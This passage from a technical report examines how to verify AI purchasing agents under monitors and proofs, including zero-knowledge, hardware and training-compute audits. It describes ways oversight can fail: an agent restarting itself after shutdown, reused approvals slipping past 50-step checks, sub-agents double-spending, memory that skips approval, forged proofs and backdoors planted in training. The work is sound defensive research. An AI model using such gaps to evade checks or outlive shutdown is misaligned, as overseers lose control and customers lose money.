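Tools need their own safeguard because an agent can acquire new ones after certification. Zhou proposes a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's full tool list, including each tool's version and code. The system grants access only while the hash of the current list matches, so a purchasing agent that adds a web browser loses access until someone reauthorises it. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so the owner can change what the tool does without invalidating the certificate.

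### A different environment and an incomplete rule

A test in a simulator is evidence about real shops only to the extent that the simulator resembles them. The best way to deal with ordinary differences is to check deployed runs too. If a verifier draws 30,000 runs at random from last month's real purchases and all of them comply, the violation rate for that month was below about 1 in 10,000. This requires a complete log of purchases. The payment service can help by reporting how many charges it processed. If it reports 10,000 charges and the log contains only 9,990, ten are missing.

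Last month's runs are weak evidence of how the agent will behave if a shop changes its pages next month to manipulate it, or if it encounters a planted trigger that no efficient test can find. For those cases, the developer needs a proof that covers every possible input, which today means a proof about the wrapper.

A run can also comply with the rule and still cause harm. Suppose the agent asks, "Approve $36 for printer paper?", and the person agrees, but the cart contains a subscription that costs $36 every month. The run complies under the strict monitor because the approval has the right payee and amount. The shop makes the later charges itself after the run has ended, so a proof of compliance would be correct even though the customer would keep losing money every month.

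The developer can fix this case by adding a field to each approval that states whether the payment recurs. To find other gaps, people have to read runs that the monitor passed. If they read 300 chosen at random and find no harm, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of passed runs are harmful. Every justified customer complaint about a passed run also points to a gap in the rule or to a false input, the source-integrity problem described earlier.

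### What happens after step 50

Shutting the agent down at step 50 prevents later violations only if the agent can't start again. An agent that scheduled a task at step 30 to restart itself at midnight would get another 50 steps. The runtime therefore has to cancel scheduled tasks, and the payment service should issue a credential that expires when the run ends.

An agent that runs indefinitely needs a proof that covers any number of steps. Berrang and colleagues can produce one in zero knowledge for systems with up to about four thousand states, or two million if the system follows linear rules. Their method may work for a payment wrapper, but language models are too large for it.

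### When every 50-step check passes and the whole plan fails

An auditor might instead renew the check every 50 steps, but this can go wrong even with the stricter payment rule, which allows one payment per approval.

Suppose the auditor starts a new monitor for each window of 50 steps. If the monitor starts with an empty list of approvals, it will raise false alarms. For example, if the person approves a payment at step 48 and the agent pays at step 52, the new monitor has no record of the approval. The auditor therefore lets each new monitor read outstanding approvals from the agent's notes. The following run then passes every check.

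| Window | Approvals in the agent's notes at the start | What happens | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–50 | none | the person approves \$36 at step 3, and the agent pays \$36 at step 4 | complies |
| Steps 51–100 | $36 to the paper shop | the agent pays $36 at step 54 | complies |
| Steps 101–150 | $36 to the paper shop | the agent pays $36 at step 104 | complies |

The agent never deleted the used approval from its notes and has spent \$108 on one approval for \$36. A single monitor running for 150 steps would have flagged the payment at step 54. This could have happened without any planning by the agent, since careless note-taking has the same effect.

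The remedy is to carry the monitor's state from one window to the next. After step 4, the monitor removes the approval from its list, so the list is empty at step 50 and the payment at step 54 fails the check. An approval given at step 48 stays on the list, so a payment at step 52 passes.

The developer can do this without revealing the runs. Let $m_k$ be the agent's memory and $q_k$ the monitor's state at the end of window $k$. The developer publishes a commitment to both and proves that

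$$(m_{k-1}, q_{k-1}) \ \xrightarrow{\ 50 \text{ steps of the committed agent, no violation}\ }\ (m_k, q_k).$$

The verifier checks that each proof starts from the commitment that ended the previous one, so twenty accepted proofs cover one run of 1,000 steps. The verifier must also accept only one continuation of each commitment. Otherwise the developer could create two branches from a state with one unused approval and use that approval in both.

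These linked proofs cover only the runs that took place. To cover every possible run, the developer needs a set $I$ of memory and monitor states that contains the starting state and satisfies

$$(m, q) \in I \ \Rightarrow\ \text{every 50-step run from } (m,q) \text{ complies and ends in } I.$$

By induction, the agent then complies forever. This is again an invariant, checked every 50 steps instead of every step. Nobody can list in advance what a language model may write in its notes, so $I$ has to allow any notes. In practice, only a wrapper that ignores the notes and keeps its own list of approvals can satisfy the condition.

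### Memory, updates and sub-agents

Memory can change an agent's behaviour without changing anything in its certificate. After a few weeks, the purchasing agent's memory might include the note "this user always approves paper, so don't ask". The weights, prompts and tools are the same, and Zhou's certificate remains valid because its hash deliberately leaves out memory. A developer can clear the memory before each task, or test the agent with memories from real use. If the agent keeps its memory between tasks, the proofs have to include it in the committed state.

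Updates are easier to handle, since new weights require a new commitment and a new check. The developer should also decide what happens to unused approvals, because whoever approved an action by the old version may not have meant to approve it for the new one.

Sub-agents can spend the same approval twice. If an agent holds one approval for $36 and starts two sub-agents, each inherits a copy of the agent's list of approvals. Both can then pay $36 and pass their own checks. To prevent this, the parent has to give the approval to only one sub-agent and cross it off its own list. The payment service can enforce single use with its list of used serial numbers.

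Zhou also limits how far delegation can go. Each agent's certificate has a depth limit, and a sub-agent's must be lower than its parent's. If the parent's limit is 3 and every agent gets 50 steps, the longest chain has four agents and takes at most 200 steps, so the system as a whole has a fixed horizon again. But a sub-agent's other limits need only be as strict as its parent's. Ten sub-agents that each inherit a limit of 100 requests an hour can make 1,000 an hour between them, so a cap on the group's total needs a shared counter.

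### Certificates that rested on a known test

Some published schemes for proving properties of a hidden model, such as accuracy, fairness or differentially private training, prove less than their designers intended. Luck and colleagues examined nine such schemes and found three vulnerable to a provider who forges its training data. Another three left out some details but suggested using public test data, which would make them vulnerable too. The remaining three resisted the attack.

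The zero-knowledge proofs were sound. They showed that the committed model did well on one data set, but the schemes did not ensure that the provider had fixed its model before seeing that data set. In the experiments on accuracy and fairness, a provider who knew only a small part of the data could mislead the auditor. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the test data did not reveal the forgery.

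The repair is the order used in the protocol for random tests: commit to the model, then draw fresh data, then prove the result. For accuracy, Luck and colleagues work out what this guarantees. Let $t$ be the error rate that the auditor wants to allow, and suppose the model passes if its measured error on $n$ fresh examples is at most $t + \delta$. A model that passes then has a true error of at most $t + 2\delta$, and the probability of a wrong verdict is at most

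$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.02$, this is below 0.1%. But a certificate for a 1% error rate then guarantees only an error rate of at most 5%, which is much too loose for unapproved payments.

The repair does not work for differentially private training. That property depends on the training data, which the provider chooses, so fresh test data cannot help. A developer that trained its agent on customers' orders could hold a valid certificate and still protect some customers less than promised. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record and that the provider prove every record carries a different person's signature. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it stops other forgeries.

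Two of the three resistant schemes check the model continuously on customers' queries rather than on a known test, but their proofs cover only the queries that customers have already sent.

### When a real hash function replaces the verifier

Non-interactive proofs have an additional gap, because the security proof for the Fiat–Shamir transform treats a real hash function as ideal. Cryptographers have long known of protocols for which the transform is insecure with every real hash function, but those protocols were designed to fail.

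Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found a failure in a standard protocol based on GKR, a widely used method for checking large computations with sumcheck. For any choice of hash function, they constructed a program for which a prover can produce an accepted proof of a false output. They also showed how to rewrite any program into one that behaves identically but allows such forgeries. A verifier therefore can't judge whether a proof is trustworthy from the program's behavior alone, because how the program is written also matters.

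The assumption that failed is that the hash function stays unpredictable even when the program in the proof can compute the same function. This matters most when the developer writes the program, as it might for the purchasing agent's runtime. The verifier has several defences:

- It can compile the program itself from public source code, so the developer has no chance to choose a harmful version.
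- It can require a hash function that is too complex for the program to compute.
- It can choose the hash function after the developer has fixed the program. Khovratovich and colleagues also have attacks that work in this case, but they are less practical or need extra assumptions.
- It can stay online and send real random challenges, which removes the hash function altogether.

The result means that a regulator should review the program behind a proof as carefully as the proof system. It does not show that existing inference proofs are forged or easy to forge.

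### The December 2026 findings in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and come from NIST, the US standards institute. The statement does not mention zero-knowledge proofs, so it neither gives a reason to reject any particular proof system nor shows that all of them are unaffected.

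An advisory that the US National Security Agency issued a few days earlier offers a clue, though its public wording is inconclusive. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes its list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list includes most elliptic curves, which supply the groups for many commitments. It also includes pairings, which are operations on some of those curves that let a verifier check products of hidden numbers. Valsorda infers that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already favoured the same alternatives.

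If Valsorda is right, several of the systems in this report would need replacing. Berrang and colleagues use pairings in one of their schemes and Pedersen commitments in the other. Gopalakrishna's gateway uses a Pedersen commitment too, $C = vG + rH$, where $v$ is the price and $r$ is random. It binds the agent only because nobody can find the number $h$ for which $H = hG$. Anyone who knew $h$ could open the commitment to another price $v'$ by using

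$$r' = r + \frac{v - v'}{h},$$

so an agent that had committed to \$45 could later claim \$36. The price would remain secret, because $C$ is equally likely for every $v$. A break would therefore let developers lie without exposing what they had hidden. Forged signatures would cause similar trouble, since a developer could invent approvals from the customer's device.

The companies that hold the unpublished findings also sell agents, so if one of the findings applied to a proof system, the prover would be among the few parties able to forge proofs. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the possibility is a good reason for a regulator not to rely on a single assumption.

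A regulator could require proof systems that use only hash functions, such as those built on hash trees. For important claims, it could ask for two proofs based on different assumptions, so that a forger would have to break both. It should also record when each proof arrived, because a proof received before anyone could break its assumptions remains good evidence after they are broken.

Choosing newer cryptography is not enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, but these cover key exchange and signatures, so that confidence doesn't automatically extend to a zero-knowledge proof system, even one based on similar mathematics.

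### What can leak despite zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the claim is true, but the claim itself can give away a lot, and so can the way the developer produces the proof.

**Specifications and certificates.** The agent described earlier has a \$40 spending limit and a secret rule to buy a \$6 item only while its total is at most \$30, so its total can never exceed \$36. If the developer publishes a certificate with the invariant "the total is at most \$36", readers learn the agent's real maximum. The invariant "the total is at most \$40" also proves compliance but reveals only the public limit. A developer should therefore publish the loosest certificate that still proves the claim. Berrang and colleagues leave it to the user to choose a certificate that doesn't reveal the system, and describe finding a systematic way to do so as an open problem.

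A public tool list can also help competitors. Zhou offers a version of the certificate that lets an agent prove it has a permitted set of tools without showing the list. Checking this version takes 13.8 milliseconds instead of about 0.1. It also relies on pairings, so it would be at risk if the NSA's list reflects a new attack.

**Timing and size.** Sable takes over four times as long to prove a run of 16,384 tokens as one of 4,096, so anyone who can see how long the developer takes to answer a challenge can estimate how much the agent read and wrote. The time needed to find a certificate may also depend on the secret system. The developer can pad every run to the same length and release all proofs on a fixed schedule, though this adds work for short runs.

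Each yes-or-no verdict can reveal one bit about the agent, even when the proof behind it is perfectly zero knowledge. Suppose a verifier may choose its own questions and wants to find the secret total above which the agent never buys. It asks, "Does the agent ever buy when its total is above \$20?" If the answer is yes, it asks about \$30, and if not, about \$10. There are 4,000 possible values in cents up to \$40, so 12 questions are enough to find the threshold exactly. A developer can prevent this by agreeing on the full list of properties in advance and proving only that all of them hold.

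A failed check reveals more than a passed one. If a regulator announces that the purchasing agent failed the payment rule, dishonest shops learn that some page makes it pay without approval. The regulator may therefore want to wait to publish the result until the developer has had time to fix the agent.

### Attested hardware, replays and evaluators inside the company

Zero-knowledge proofs are one way to check an agent in confidence. Other methods can handle larger models or vaguer questions, but they require the verifier to trust a chip maker or a group of people.

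**Attested hardware**, such as the enclave in Gopalakrishna's proposal, isolates a program and uses a key from the manufacturer to sign a hash of the loaded code and weights. A customer can check that this hash matches the one the auditor approved, which links the certificate to the deployed agent without a proof about the model's arithmetic.

The same chip could run the auditor's secret test on the developer's secret weights and output only the verdict. The 30,000 long runs that Sable needs about 138 days to prove would take about three days to execute.

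But attested hardware requires the verifier to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this is a problem for international agreements, because only a handful of companies control the designs. They estimate that new chips built for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. Zhou adds that attested hardware does not make an agent's tools or records trustworthy. An attested agent can still acquire a dangerous tool, and without tamper-evident logs nobody can reconstruct what it did.

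**Replaying outputs** means that someone runs the agent again on the recorded inputs and compares the results. Zhou shows that if a substitute model passes $n$ random replay checks, one can conclude with confidence $1 - \alpha$ that it differs from the declared model at a rate of at most

$$\varepsilon \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 100 checks, $\varepsilon$ is about 3%, the same as for 100 clean test runs. Replays take little compute, but whoever runs them needs the weights and the logs. The model must also give nearly the same answer each time, and some of the models Zhou tested did not.

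**Embedded evaluators** work inside the company, where they can examine the agent, its code and its logs directly. They can investigate questions that no one has turned into a formula. For the purchasing agent, they could check whether another route to the payment service bypasses the wrapper, or whether the payment rule misses subscriptions.

Outsiders, however, have to trust the evaluators' judgment. If the company is allowed to redact the evaluators' report, readers may see the conclusion but not the evidence behind it.

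| Method | What outsiders have to trust | What the developer reveals | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | the cryptographic assumptions and the program being proved | the claim and the verdict, and possibly timing | proving time |
| Attested hardware | the manufacturer and the chip's physical security | a hash of the program and weights | supply of suitable chips |
| Replay | whoever reruns the agent | weights and logs, to that party | models whose outputs vary |
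| Embedded evaluators | the evaluators and the access they receive | a great deal to the evaluators, less to the public | number of qualified people |

These methods work well together. Embedded evaluators could confirm that all payments go through the wrapper, attested hardware could show that the approved version is still running, and a zero-knowledge proof could settle a dispute about one customer's charge.

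### Proving how a frontier model was trained

A regulator may also want evidence about training, for instance that a developer stayed below a limit on computing power. Staying below the limit is a safety property of the training run, because a developer that exceeds it cannot undo the violation. Current laws that set such thresholds rely on developers' own reports.

Two governance analyses cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs promising for this purpose but impractical for frontier models. Shavit judged that the proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. Baker and colleagues reported that they would reveal some information about the model's architecture and add an estimated overhead of about $5 \times 10^5$. That overhead would be too large for any developer, whether the figure is a multiple or a percentage.

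Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the cost comes from trying to prove everything. In June 2026 they proposed a design that works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the architecture, the data and the initial weights.
2. During training, its processors hash selected intermediate results and publish the hashes.
3. A device belonging to the auditor records hashes of the traffic between machines, so the developer cannot invent a training run that never took place.
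4. The auditor picks steps at random. The developer recomputes them and proves in zero knowledge that they match the commitments and the recorded traffic.

The proof would check the processors' actual floating-point arithmetic, so the developer would not have to train a whole-number version of the model. This requires training to be exactly repeatable. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, making training repeatable slowed it by 1.6% to 8.2%. For a \$100 million training run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the total extra cost would be \$2 million to \$10 million, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years.

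Their estimate and Baker and colleagues' cover different things. The lower one includes the extra work during training but not the work of producing the proofs, and it assumes the auditor checks only some steps. Like partial proofs of a random test, this catches widespread cheating but not rare cheating. If a developer tampers with ten steps out of a million, an auditor who checks 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of picking at least one of them. A few tampered steps matter little for a limit on total computing power, but they might be enough to plant a backdoor.

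The design also has thirteen open problems. Making one common way of splitting a model across processors exactly repeatable reduces its communication speed by 64% to 89%. The first version would cover only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It would leave out the later reinforcement learning in which a developer might teach a purchasing agent to ask before it pays.
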